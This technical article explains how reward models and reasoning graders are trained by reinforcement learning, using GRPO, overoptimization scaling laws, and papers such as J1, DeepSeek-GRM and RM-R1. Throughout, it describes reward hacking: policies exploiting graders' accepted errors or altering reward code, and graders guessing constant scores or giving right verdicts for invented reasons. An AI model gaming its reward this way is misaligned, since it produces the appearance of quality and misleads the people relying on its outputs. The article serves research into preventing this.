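# Reward models trained by reinforcement learning, and how their errors carry into the models they grade

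## Background: graders, policies and two levels of training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure assigns that output a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. In chess, the result of the game can serve as the reward. A short story or a piece of advice has no comparable result, so developers often train a second model to assign the reward. Researchers call this second model a reward model, a judge or a verifier, depending on its form and task. Here, *grader* refers to all of them.

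Developers have usually trained graders by supervised learning on examples labeled with the correct verdict. Some newer pipelines apply reinforcement learning to the grader too. The grader is first rewarded for matching known labels, and its verdicts then become the reward for another model.

### From labels to a grader to a policy

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline of this kind in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. First, gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, read user instructions with candidate answers and gave each answer a whole-number score from 0 to 9, producing about 164,000 scored examples. Smaller models from the Qwen3 family then learned to reproduce the scores. Those that reason before scoring first learned to imitate the large model's written reasoning, and were then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward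 that rose as their score approached the large model's score.

The trained graders were then used to train other models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama answered instructions from a new set of about 117,000, a grader scored the answers, and the scores served as Llama's reward for up to 1,200 training steps. Finally, gpt-oss-120b was used again to score the trained model's answers to 1,000 held-out test instructions.

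Llama is the *policy* here, the model that training changes so that it produces better answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what has happened so far. For a language model, the action is the answer or the next piece of it. The *label source* supplies the verdicts that the grader learns to match. In this case it is a stronger model, but it could also be a panel of experts, a set of reference answers, or pairs of answers constructed so that one is worse. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to obtain labels without human annotators.

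The *reference evaluator* is a separate evaluator that measures how good the policy has become. Papers often call it "gold", but it can be wrong like any other evaluator. In the pipeline above, gpt-oss-120b both supplies the labels and serves as the reference evaluator. This makes the experiment controlled, because the same standard applies at every stage. But if gpt-oss-120b makes a mistake consistently, the mistake will enter the labels and the final measurement won't detect it.

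Two rates describe the errors of a grader that only accepts or rejects answers. The *true-positive rate* is the share of right answers it accepts, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. An *accepted error* is a wrong or bad answer that the grader rewards. *Static accuracy* is how often the grader agrees with the labels on a set of answers that stays fixed as policies train.

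Even when a grader has a low false-positive rate, many of the answers it rewards can be wrong. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. On a question that the policy gets right 80 percent of the time, about 1 in 80 accepted answers is wrong. On a question that it gets right only 5 percent of the time, nearly half are wrong, because far more of the policy's answers are wrong to begin with. The grader's rewards are therefore much less reliable on hard questions than on easy ones, even before the policy has learned anything about the grader's weaknesses.

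*Reward hacking* begins when the policy learns about the errors the grader accepts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes it as getting more reward than intended by exploiting loopholes in the process that determines the reward. An agent can interfere with that process, for instance by altering the code that computes the reward, or it can find behavior that the reward function overrates. With a learned grader, the second route means raising the reward by producing errors the grader accepts instead of better answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes reward hacking in terms of probability, with training making the policy more likely to produce outputs that score well on the substitute objective while the real objective gets worse. An occasional accepted error is therefore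 only a grading mistake, and reward hacking requires the policy to drift systematically toward such errors.

### Rules, scores and written verdicts

The simplest grader is a *rule-based checker*, a program that compares a final answer with a reference answer or runs tests on submitted code. It takes little compute, and eloquent writing can't make it accept a wrong answer. But it checks only what its rule specifies. As Wang and colleagues point out, a check on the final answer gives a correct guess with invented reasoning the same reward as a careful derivation. The method also needs clearly structured reference answers. According to *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), this is why research on rule-checked rewards has mostly been limited to math word problems, code generation and logic puzzles.

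A *scalar reward model* is a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number. It usually learns from comparisons, in which a person or another model has marked one of two answers as better. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that answer *a* beats answer *b* depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

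Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The model outputs a score without an explanation.

A *generative grader* writes text, often including reasoning, either before its verdict or as the verdict itself. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gave this approach much of its present form. Its grader answers whether a solution is correct, and the score is the probability the grader assigns to the word "Yes". In the fuller version, the grader first writes a step-by-step check of the solution. The researchers sample 32 such checks and average the scores, because any single check can contain a mistake.

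In one of their examples, a man replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10 a month, and Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each with 20 percent off for the pair. The candidate solution treats $10 as the full price of the pair, discounts it to $8, and reports a saving of $42 instead of $34. A grader that outputs only a number gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The generative grader worked out that the pair costs $16, answered "No", and averaged 0.0015. The gap was smaller on a harder problem about the equation of a line, where the solution contains an algebra error. The number-only grader gave it 0.827 and the generative one 0.438, so a good part of the generative grader's sampled checks must have leaned toward accepting the error.

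Zhang and colleagues tested their graders by *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N candidate solutions and the grader picks one. This raised the share of problems that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 73 to 93.4 percent. They trained the graders to imitate written checks, without reinforcement learning, and did not train a policy against them. Picking the best of a few dozen answers from a fixed model is also a much easier test for a grader than training, where the model can adapt to the grader over thousands of updates.

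Developers want generative graders mostly for tasks that no program can check, such as writing a moving story or giving advice that suits the person who asked for it. A model that can reason in text before it decides seems better able to judge these answers than one that must give a score immediately. The grader's verdict can also be checked against a known label, even when no program can check the answer itself. Developers can therefore use reinforcement learning on the grader in areas where they have no direct way to use it on the policy. However, this check only measures agreement with the label, which may be wrong about the quality of the answer.

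Reasoning graders also need a lot of computing, because they have to process and generate reasoning about every answer the policy samples. This can take at least as much computing as the policy uses. Liu and colleagues trained the policy on four machines with eight graphics processors each and set aside four more such machines just to host the reasoning graders.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

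Many of these pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods commonly trained an extra network, the critic, to predict the expected reward on each prompt. GRPO gets this baseline with less compute by comparing the rewards of several answers to the same prompt.

Take a group of eight answers and a grader that gives 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The policy writes the eight answers, the grader returns eight rewards, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each answer by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

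$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The policy is then updated so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and answers with negative advantages less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits how much a single round can change the policy. In an example from Yamani's Hugging Face course chapter, *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, an answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7, a ratio of 1.4, but with a limit of 0.2 the objective counts the ratio only up to 1.2. The original method also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. This penalty is now less common, and the widely used implementation described in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation sets it to zero by default.

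The table gives the results for a group of eight. Like Yamani, it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the summed squared deviations by seven instead of eight. The last column is the factor that multiplies the contrast between accepted and rejected answers in the update for the whole group.

| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer | Factor for the whole group |
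|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

In the row where the grader accepts one answer, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.354, so the accepted answer gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.47. When the grader accepts seven answers, the standard deviation is the same, but each accepted answer is only 0.125 above the mean and gets 0.35. A single accepted answer therefore pushes the policy seven times as hard as each of seven accepted answers does.

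This holds for each answer. For the prompt as a whole the pattern is different, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The total update is largest when the group splits evenly, and it vanishes when all eight verdicts agree, because there is then nothing to compare. A lone acceptance gives about two thirds of the factor of an even split, with all of the upward push on one answer. (They use the population standard deviation, which divides by eight, so their figures are about 7 percent higher. In that convention the advantage of an accepted answer has the compact form $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where *p* is the accepted share, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives.)

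Rewards are GRPO's only information about an answer's quality, so a lone accepted error gets the same advantage of 2.47 as a lone correct answer. Suppose a question is so hard that all eight answers are wrong. A perfect grader rejects them all, and the policy learns nothing from the group. A grader with a 5 percent false-positive rate that errs independently on each answer will accept at least one of the eight about 34 percent of the time. When it does, it usually accepts exactly one, and the policy learns to write more answers like that error. False rejections cause a similar problem on easy questions. If all eight answers are right and the grader rejects one, that answer gets −2.47.

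Some variants soften the effect. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), for example, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. A lone accepted answer then gets 0.875, and each of four accepted answers gets 0.5. The rare acceptance still gets the larger push, but the ratio is 1.75 instead of the original formula's 2.6 or so. Nathan Lambert notes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that leaving out the division may hurt where learning from the single correct attempt matters. The division therefore helps most when a rare accepted answer is correct and does the most damage when the answer was accepted in error. According to Hugging Face, its software still divides by default, though the documentation warns that this can bias training by question difficulty.

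The same algorithm can train the grader. The prompt is then an answer to judge, the group is a set of verdicts on that answer, and the reward depends on agreement with the label. Liu and colleagues used groups of eight at both levels. If the label is wrong and only one of the eight verdicts matches it, that verdict gets a large advantage.

### Where the question comes from

Researchers worried about this chain of training before anyone had built it. In 2018, Leike and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed splitting the problem of getting an agent to do what its user wants into two parts. A reward model would learn the user's intentions from feedback, and reinforcement learning would train the agent to earn high scores from the reward model. They assumed that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, a reviewer can often tell that a research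 paper is good without being able to write it.

For tasks too complex for a person to evaluate alone, they suggested *recursive reward modeling*, in which agents trained on narrower tasks help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. To train an agent that writes novels, for example, the user might rely on assistants that summarize the plot and check the grammar. Those assistants would be trained in the same way, so their mistakes could mislead the user and end up in the next agent. "An important open question is whether errors accumulate", they wrote, and they hoped that a well-designed process might dampen small mistakes. Their paper also reproduced an Atari experiment by Ibarz and colleagues that already gave some reason for concern. A new agent trained against a frozen reward model, and its score according to that model rose while its actual score in the game collapsed.

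Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured that kind of collapse in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score. The "gold" evaluator in later work comes from this setup.

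The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept climbing. To describe the curve, they measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point, using *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With *d* as the square root of that divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

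where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first term is the gain from optimization and the second is the loss from exploiting the grader. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log *d* = α/β − 1, so a smaller β means that the policy can train for longer before it starts to get worse. More labels and larger graders both gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons the graders were hardly better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, later tied the useful amount of optimization to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

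Random noise in the grader would probably not produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues analyzed the case where the grader's score equals the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for favorable noise, so the true score rises more slowly than the measured one, but it keeps rising. A falling true score therefore suggests either noise with a different distribution or errors with a pattern that the policy can find and exploit. Patterned errors are more worrying for anyone training a policy against a grader, because averaging over more samples does not remove them.

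That study used reinforcement learning to train only the policy, and supervised learning to train the graders. When developers also train the grader by reinforcement learning, they optimize twice, each time against an imperfect target. The grader may exploit its labels by learning any feature that predicts them, including the label source's habitual mistakes. The policy may then exploit the grader. Errors in the labels could shrink if they are scattered without a pattern and the grader smooths them out. They could also pass through unchanged, or grow if the policy finds the kind of answer that triggers them and produces it everywhere. Leike and colleagues left open which of these happens and under what conditions, and the same question now arises with reinforcement learning at both levels.

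## Training the grader against known labels

To train a grader by reinforcement learning, a developer first collects questions with answers whose quality is already known. The grader reads a question with its answers and writes several judgments, each ending in a verdict. A program extracts each verdict and compares it with the label to compute the reward for GRPO. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a judgment with bad reasoning gets the same reward as one with good reasoning if both end in the same verdict. During training, the developer saves copies of the grader, called checkpoints, and keeps the one that agrees best with labels held back from training.

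The developer also has to choose between a *pairwise* grader, which picks the better of two answers, and a *pointwise* grader, which gives each answer a score. Labels for pairs are easier to get, because people and programs can often tell which of two answers is better without knowing how good either one is. But GRPO needs a score for every answer, so a developer training a policy with a pairwise grader must convert its comparisons into scores or use a different algorithm.

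Developers can also train a reasoning grader by imitation, but in one comparison this worked much less well than reinforcement learning. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to pick the better of two short stories. Before training, its verdicts matched 60.0 percent of the labels. Fine-tuning with STaR, which trains a model on its own reasoning that reached the right result, raised agreement to 60.7 percent. Imitating the written reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model raised it to 64.7 percent, and reinforcement learning with GRPO raised it to 83.2 percent.

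### Where the labels come from

Experts can score answers directly, as they did with the proofs used to train DeepSeekMath-V2 (covered in the next section), but this is slow and expensive. Experts also disagree about borderline answers, and any convention they share, such as leniency about skipped steps, will appear throughout the labels.

Votes from ordinary readers are cheaper. The labels in the short-story experiment come from votes on Reddit, where people post stories in response to the same prompt. A story's votes also depend on when it was posted and how many people saw it, so LitBench, the dataset used, filters the pairs of stories by vote margin, engagement, posting time and length. The remaining labels still measure popularity, which overlaps only partly with literary quality.

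For questions with a single correct result, a rule-based checker can supply the labels. These labels are consistent and easy to produce, but they don't account for the reasoning behind the result.

Developers can also construct pairs by making one answer worse on purpose. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 8,000 pairs of programs from a dataset whose makers had inserted bugs into working code, so it was nearly certain which program was better. But a grader trained on such pairs may learn to recognize how the worse answer was made and ignore what is wrong with it. The dataset's makers removed comments that pointed to the errors, presumably for this reason.

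Chen and colleagues found an extreme case of such a giveaway in the Skywork collection, a popular set of 80,000 preference pairs. In one subset, about 30 percent of the collection and mostly mathematics and code, every rejected answer contained a marker that opens a chat turn, and no accepted answer did. A grader could get the whole subset right by looking for the marker, without checking any mathematics, so the grader would learn nothing useful even if every label were correct. Chen and colleagues left the subset out.

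The last common source of labels is a stronger model's verdicts, which a developer can collect for any question. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter grader on the Reddit votes until it agreed with 79 percent of held-out votes, then used it to label about 21,800 story pairs for the smaller graders. A single model's errors are likely to be more consistent than a crowd's, because the same biases affect every label. Developers sometimes correct such labels by hand or with another model. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) relabeled part of UltraFeedback, a public set of AI-written preference labels, because of quality problems.

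### Three reward formulas

Suppose the label is a score *s\** on a scale that runs from 0 to *K*, and the grader's verdict is *s*. Three formulas are common. The right-or-wrong reward is 1 if *s* equals *s\** and 0 otherwise. The other two give partial credit for coming close:

$$R_{\text{abs}} = 1 - \frac{|s - s^*|}{K} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{sq}} = 1 - \left(\frac{s - s^*}{K}\right)^2$$

On a scale from 0 to 9, a verdict of 5 on an answer labeled 7 earns 0 under a right-or-wrong reward, 0.78 under one minus the scaled absolute error, and 0.95 under one minus the scaled squared error. In GRPO, a verdict's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the others in its group. The table shows the reward, then the resulting advantage, for each of four verdicts on the same answer.

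| Verdict (label is 7) | Right or wrong | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 → 1.50 | 1 → 0.86 | 1 → 0.59 |
| 6 | 0 → −0.50 | 0.89 → 0.48 | 0.99 → 0.54 |
| 5 | 0 → −0.50 | 0.78 → 0.10 | 0.95 → 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 → −0.50 | 0.33 → −1.43 | 0.56 → −1.49 |

If the correct label is 7, the right-or-wrong reward penalizes a verdict of 6 as much as a verdict of 1. Squared error penalizes the 1 heavily and the 6 only slightly more than a correct 7. Once the grader stops making large mistakes, however, GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain, so training distinguishes 6 from 7 more strongly.

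GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. The choice of *K* therefore makes no difference here, and rewards of +1 for right and −1 for wrong train the grader exactly as 1 and 0 would. When the grader judges a pair of answers and the label only names the better one, developers mostly use one of these two right-or-wrong rewards.

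### J1: training on constructed pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on 22,000 constructed pairs, each with a better and a worse answer to the same question. About 17,000 of the questions come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 5,000 come from MATH, a set of competition problems. For each chat question, a language model produced the worse answer by writing a "noisy" variant of the question and answering that instead. This answer can be fluent and well organized but address a slightly different question. For each math problem, the worse answer was a model's sampled answer that did not match the reference result.

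Pairwise graders often favor an answer because of its position. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the starting model for the smaller J1, changed its verdict on 44 percent of the pairs in one benchmark when the two answers were swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore put both orders of every pair into the same training batch. The grader wrote five judgments for each order and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers also tried a *consistency reward*, which gives 1 only when the grader is right in both orders.

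The two tables, one for each model size, show the percentage of correct verdicts for J1, its starting models and three alternatives. The R1-distilled models learned from 800,000 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. EvalPlanner was trained on the same pairs as J1 with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones without a separate reward during training.

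| Benchmark (8B graders) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | R1-distilled | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4 | 59.4 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7 | 58.4 | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 73.7 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.5 | 30.2 | 42.0 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 40.9 | 45.3 | 48.3 |

| Benchmark (70B graders) | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-distilled | EvalPlanner | J1 | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) |
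|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 65.9 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 68.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 71.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 76.5 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 86.9 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 46.0 | 56.6 | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 69.3 | 71.7 |

PPE Preference contains choices that people made between chatbot answers, while PPE Correctness contains pairs in which one answer is verifiably right. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench tests whether a grader can detect small differences in content without being swayed by style, and FollowBenchEval uses instructions with several constraints. JudgeBench consists of difficult pairs written by GPT-4o. On JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval, a verdict counts as correct only if it is right with the two answers shown in both orders, so random guessing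 would score 25 percent.

J1 improved on its starting models on every benchmark, but the gains were uneven. At 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 7.2 points on PPE Correctness but by only 0.4 on PPE Preference. Training on constructed pairs seems to have made the larger grader better at spotting definite errors but hardly any better at matching people's preferences. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a grader on stories or advice, where definite errors are rarely the issue.

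Some of the smaller differences in the tables probably mean little. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, the 8B model's score fell by 6.3 points on FollowBenchEval and rose by 2.9 on JudgeBench. Under standard GRPO, the two reward schemes give identical advantages unless they treat unreadable verdicts differently, so most of these changes are probably variation between training runs. FollowBenchEval has only 205 pairs, so 6.3 points is 13 pairs. At 70 billion parameters, J1 leads EvalPlanner by 8 and 12 pairs on the two smallest benchmarks. Whitehouse and colleagues also used overall accuracy on RewardBench to choose which checkpoint to report, so J1's score on that benchmark is probably slightly too high.

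J1 70B scored 69.6 on the two PPE sets combined, against 62.2 for DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter grader described below. Whitehouse and colleagues also credit their synthetic data for this lead, but much of it may come from the larger starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already scored 65.8 before this training.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1, without collecting any scores as labels. The grader reads the two answers of a pair separately and gives each a score from 0 to 10, and both judgments receive a reward of 1 if the better answer scores higher. The order of the answers can't affect the scores, but the scores can tie. On PPE Correctness, the pointwise 8B model ranked 53.8 percent of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4 percent, while the pairwise model was right in both orders on only 39.1 percent. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise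 format does better on this stricter measure. However, if ties were settled by a coin toss, the pointwise model would be right about 58.5 percent of the time, which is almost exactly the pairwise model's average over single orders. The two formats seem to be about equally accurate, with uncertainty appearing as ties in the pointwise model and as verdicts that reverse with the order in the pairwise model.

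Combining several judgments helps the pointwise format more than the pairwise one. Averaging 32 scores raised the 70B pointwise model from 65.0 to 74.8 percent on PPE Correctness, largely because averages rarely tie. A majority vote over 32 judgments raised the pairwise model from 72.9 to 73.7 percent.

### A bonus that cancels

Raychev and colleagues also tried to reward consistency across the two orders, but their method had almost no effect. Their program sampled eight judgments in each order and took the majority verdict in each. If both majorities were right, every correct judgment earned an extra point. All correct judgments in a group therefore earned the same reward, either 1 or 2.

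Let $a_i$ be 1 if judgment *i* is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c* be the group's multiplier, either 1 or 2. The reward is $c\,a_i$. The group's mean becomes $c\,\bar{a}$ and its standard deviation $c\,s$, where $\bar{a}$ and *s* are the values without the bonus. With ε as the tiny constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{c\,a_i - c\,\bar{a}}{c\,s + \varepsilon} = \frac{a_i - \bar{a}}{s + \varepsilon / c}$$

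Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier *c*, except in the negligible term ε/*c*. For example, if two of eight judgments are correct and each earns 1, the mean is 0.25, the standard deviation is 0.463 and each correct judgment has an advantage of 1.62. If each earns 2, the mean and standard deviation double to 0.5 and 0.926, so the advantage is still 1.62. The bonus raises the reward in the training logs without changing what the grader learns. Raychev and colleagues point this out and do not credit the bonus for their results. Under a variant such as Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, the same bonus would double the size of the update for consistent pairs.

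J1's consistency reward avoids this problem, but the reason depends on how the five judgments from one order are matched with the five from the other, which Whitehouse and colleagues do not specify. If they match judgments one to one, a correct judgment earns 1 when its partner is also correct and 0 when it isn't. Correct judgments in the same group can then earn different rewards, so there is no common multiplier to cancel. This adds noise, because each judgment's reward depends partly on a partner it doesn't influence. If they instead require the whole group in the other order to pass some test, such as a correct majority, the multiplier is 1 or 0. A multiplier of 0 makes all rewards in the group equal, so the group produces no update. The reward then filters out pairs the grader gets wrong in the other order.

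The results also suggest that the consistency reward had an effect, though not quite the one a developer would want. We can calculate from the accuracies on PPE Correctness how often the 8B model was right in both orders, in only one, or in neither.

| Reward used with both orders | Right in both | Right in one | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 39.1% | 39.4% | 21.5% |
| Consistency | 43.9% | 28.8% | 27.3% |

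With the consistency reward, far fewer verdicts depended on the order. But slightly more became wrong in both orders than became right in both, and average accuracy fell by half a point. A developer can detect a verdict that changes with the order by asking once in each order, and discard it. This check misses errors that appear in both orders, so the consistency reward may have made some detectable errors undetectable. The main J1 results in the earlier tables come from the version without the consistency reward.

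### Other ways to train a reasoning grader

Liu and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built DeepSeek-GRM on Google's Gemma-2-27B. It gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10 and can rate one answer or many at a time. Before scoring, it writes *principles*, the criteria it will apply to the question at hand. Whether this helps depends on the principles. In a preliminary test on difficult chat questions, GPT-4o chose the better answer 76.1 percent of the time without principles and 75.9 percent with principles it wrote itself. With only principles that had already led to correct verdicts, it reached 77.8 percent. The training is meant to make DeepSeek-GRM write principles that lead to correct verdicts.

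The grader first learns to imitate judgments from a larger DeepSeek model, excluding those that disagree with the label. The larger model saw the correct verdict in advance for some examples, and its critiques of these sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. The grader then trains with GRPO on 237,000 labeled examples. A judgment earns +1 if it scores the best answer strictly higher than all the others, and −1 otherwise. When there is only one answer, its score must match a label of 1 or 0.

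This second stage was sensitive to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths and found the highest, 0.08, the most stable. With weak penalties, the grader tended to collapse on parts of some benchmarks, such as ordinary chat. J1's 70B model, by contrast, was trained without this penalty.

DeepSeek-GRM averaged 68.8 across the benchmarks after imitation and 69.9 after reinforcement learning. Adding up the scores from 32 judgments raised the average to 71.0, and counting only the 16 picked by a second model, trained to predict which judgments are correct, raised it to 72.8. With this selection, sampling more judgments added more than reinforcement learning did. On PPE Correctness, the grader scored 59.8 percent after training, while a scalar reward model with the same base and compatible training data scored 66.7. Liu and colleagues suggest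 that scalar models may pick up hidden features of the answers, whereas a generative grader needs stronger reasoning to check them. On RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the scalar model scored 57.9 and the grader scored 69.0.

RM-R1 is a pairwise grader that first classifies each question as reasoning or chat. For a reasoning question, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For a chat question, it writes a list of weighted criteria, called a *rubric*, explains the weights and applies them. Chen and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 8,700 judgments. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted these judgments, and about a quarter of the drafts were wrong. OpenAI's o3 received each wrong judgment with the correct verdict and wrote a new judgment that ended in that verdict. RM-R1, like DeepSeek-GRM, therefore learned partly from arguments written to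 support a verdict already given. Chen and colleagues then trained it with GRPO on 64,000 pairs, with a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct scored 85.8 percent on RewardBench, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5. Adding rubrics and the sorting step raised it to 90.8, and adding imitation before reinforcement learning raised it to 91.4. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is not enough by itself, but on this benchmark it supplied about two thirds of the gain. In a smaller model, training without the imitation stage became unstable near the end, and the reward dropped sharply. A 32B model trained to output verdicts without reasoning scored almost as well on RewardBench, with 90.9, but fell further behind on RMB, with 65.9 against 73.0.

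An example from the RM-R1 paper shows that rubrics can help a grader choose the right answer, but that the reward doesn't check the grader's reasons. Two answers list symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A grader trained without the imitation stage preferred the longer list for being comprehensive and well organized. RM-R1 gave accuracy the highest weight and chose the other answer, which matched the label. It criticized the longer list partly for including vision loss, which it called untypical. But the disease can damage the retina, and vision loss is a recognized complication. The judgment would have earned the full reward despite this doubtful reason.

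Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, kept a reward for correct verdicts but did without sampling new judgments from the grader as it learns. They started from the policy gradient, the general rule for changing a model's parameters to raise its expected reward. The reward depends only on the word that gives the verdict. For a fixed piece of reasoning, the rule then reduces to making the correct verdict more probable after that reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write eight judgments per example, kept those that matched the label, and trained the grader to imitate them. An added *margin loss* penalizes the grader unless the correct verdict is much more probable than the alternatives:

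$$\max\bigl(0,\; \gamma - \log p(\text{correct}) + \log p(\text{wrong})\bigr), \qquad \gamma = 10$$

The reasoning comes from another model and stays fixed, so this method is simpler to run than the reinforcement learning in J1 and closer to supervised learning on filtered examples. The margin loss raised the 7-billion-parameter grader's average over four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, with most of the gain coming from RMB. An alternative loss based on DPO slightly lowered the average.

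### Benchmarks instead of policies

The papers on these four graders mainly report static accuracy, and none trains a policy against the grader it introduces. Liu and colleagues leave the use of DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work and note that generative graders are much slower than scalar ones of the same size. Chen and colleagues suggest that the grader could add little delay if the policy wrote its next batch of answers while the grader judged the current one, but do not test this in a training run. A 2026 conference poster by Whitehouse and colleagues lists a follow-up called "J1-as-RM", which suggests that they went on to use J1 as a reward model.

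Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing a grader's effect on another model. They had three small models revise their answers using CompassJudger-2's critiques, and all three improved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score over three chat benchmarks, for example, rose from 50.3 to 52.3, while critiques from a competing judge lowered it to 48.2. But the models' parameters stayed the same, so the models could not learn which errors the grader accepts. Raychev and colleagues did train policies against their graders, and the graders with the highest static accuracy were often not the best rewards.

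## Right verdicts for wrong reasons, and a grader for the grader

When a grader is rewarded only for its verdict, as in RM-R1's judgment on sickle-cell disease, it can earn more reward without getting better at grading. This is reward hacking by the grader, whose reward comes from the labels just as the policy's reward later comes from the grader.

### How a grader can exploit its own reward

The simplest exploit is guessing. Suppose experts have scored a set of proofs, and 60 percent have the label 0 (fundamentally flawed), 20 percent have 0.5 (minor errors) and 20 percent have 1 (correct). Under the absolute-error reward, a grader that always answers 0 without reading the proof earns on average

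$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.7$$

Always answering 0.5 would earn 0.6, and always answering 1 would earn 0.3. An average reward of 0.7 may therefore reflect no skill. GRPO also makes the habit of answering 0 hard to unlearn, because the group produces no update if all eight judgments of a correct proof give it 0.

*CoVerRL* (2026) describes a collapse of this kind. In one comparison run, a grader learned from labels set by majority vote among a model's own answers. It came to reject nearly every answer, including the correct ones. The paper attributes this to unequal training material, since the correct answers were much alike and the wrong ones varied widely. A version trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, using GRPO instead of the older algorithm PPO, did not collapse.

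A grader can also give the right score and invent the reason. If a proof fails because its last step divides by zero, a grader that scores it 0 but objects to a correct lemma gets the same reward as one that finds the division by zero. The policy's reward uses only the score, but some pipelines also pass the criticisms back to the policy for revision, and an invented flaw misdirects the revision. A wrong reason also suggests that the grader based its score on a cue that happens to accompany bad answers, and that cue may stop predicting bad answers once the policy changes how it writes.

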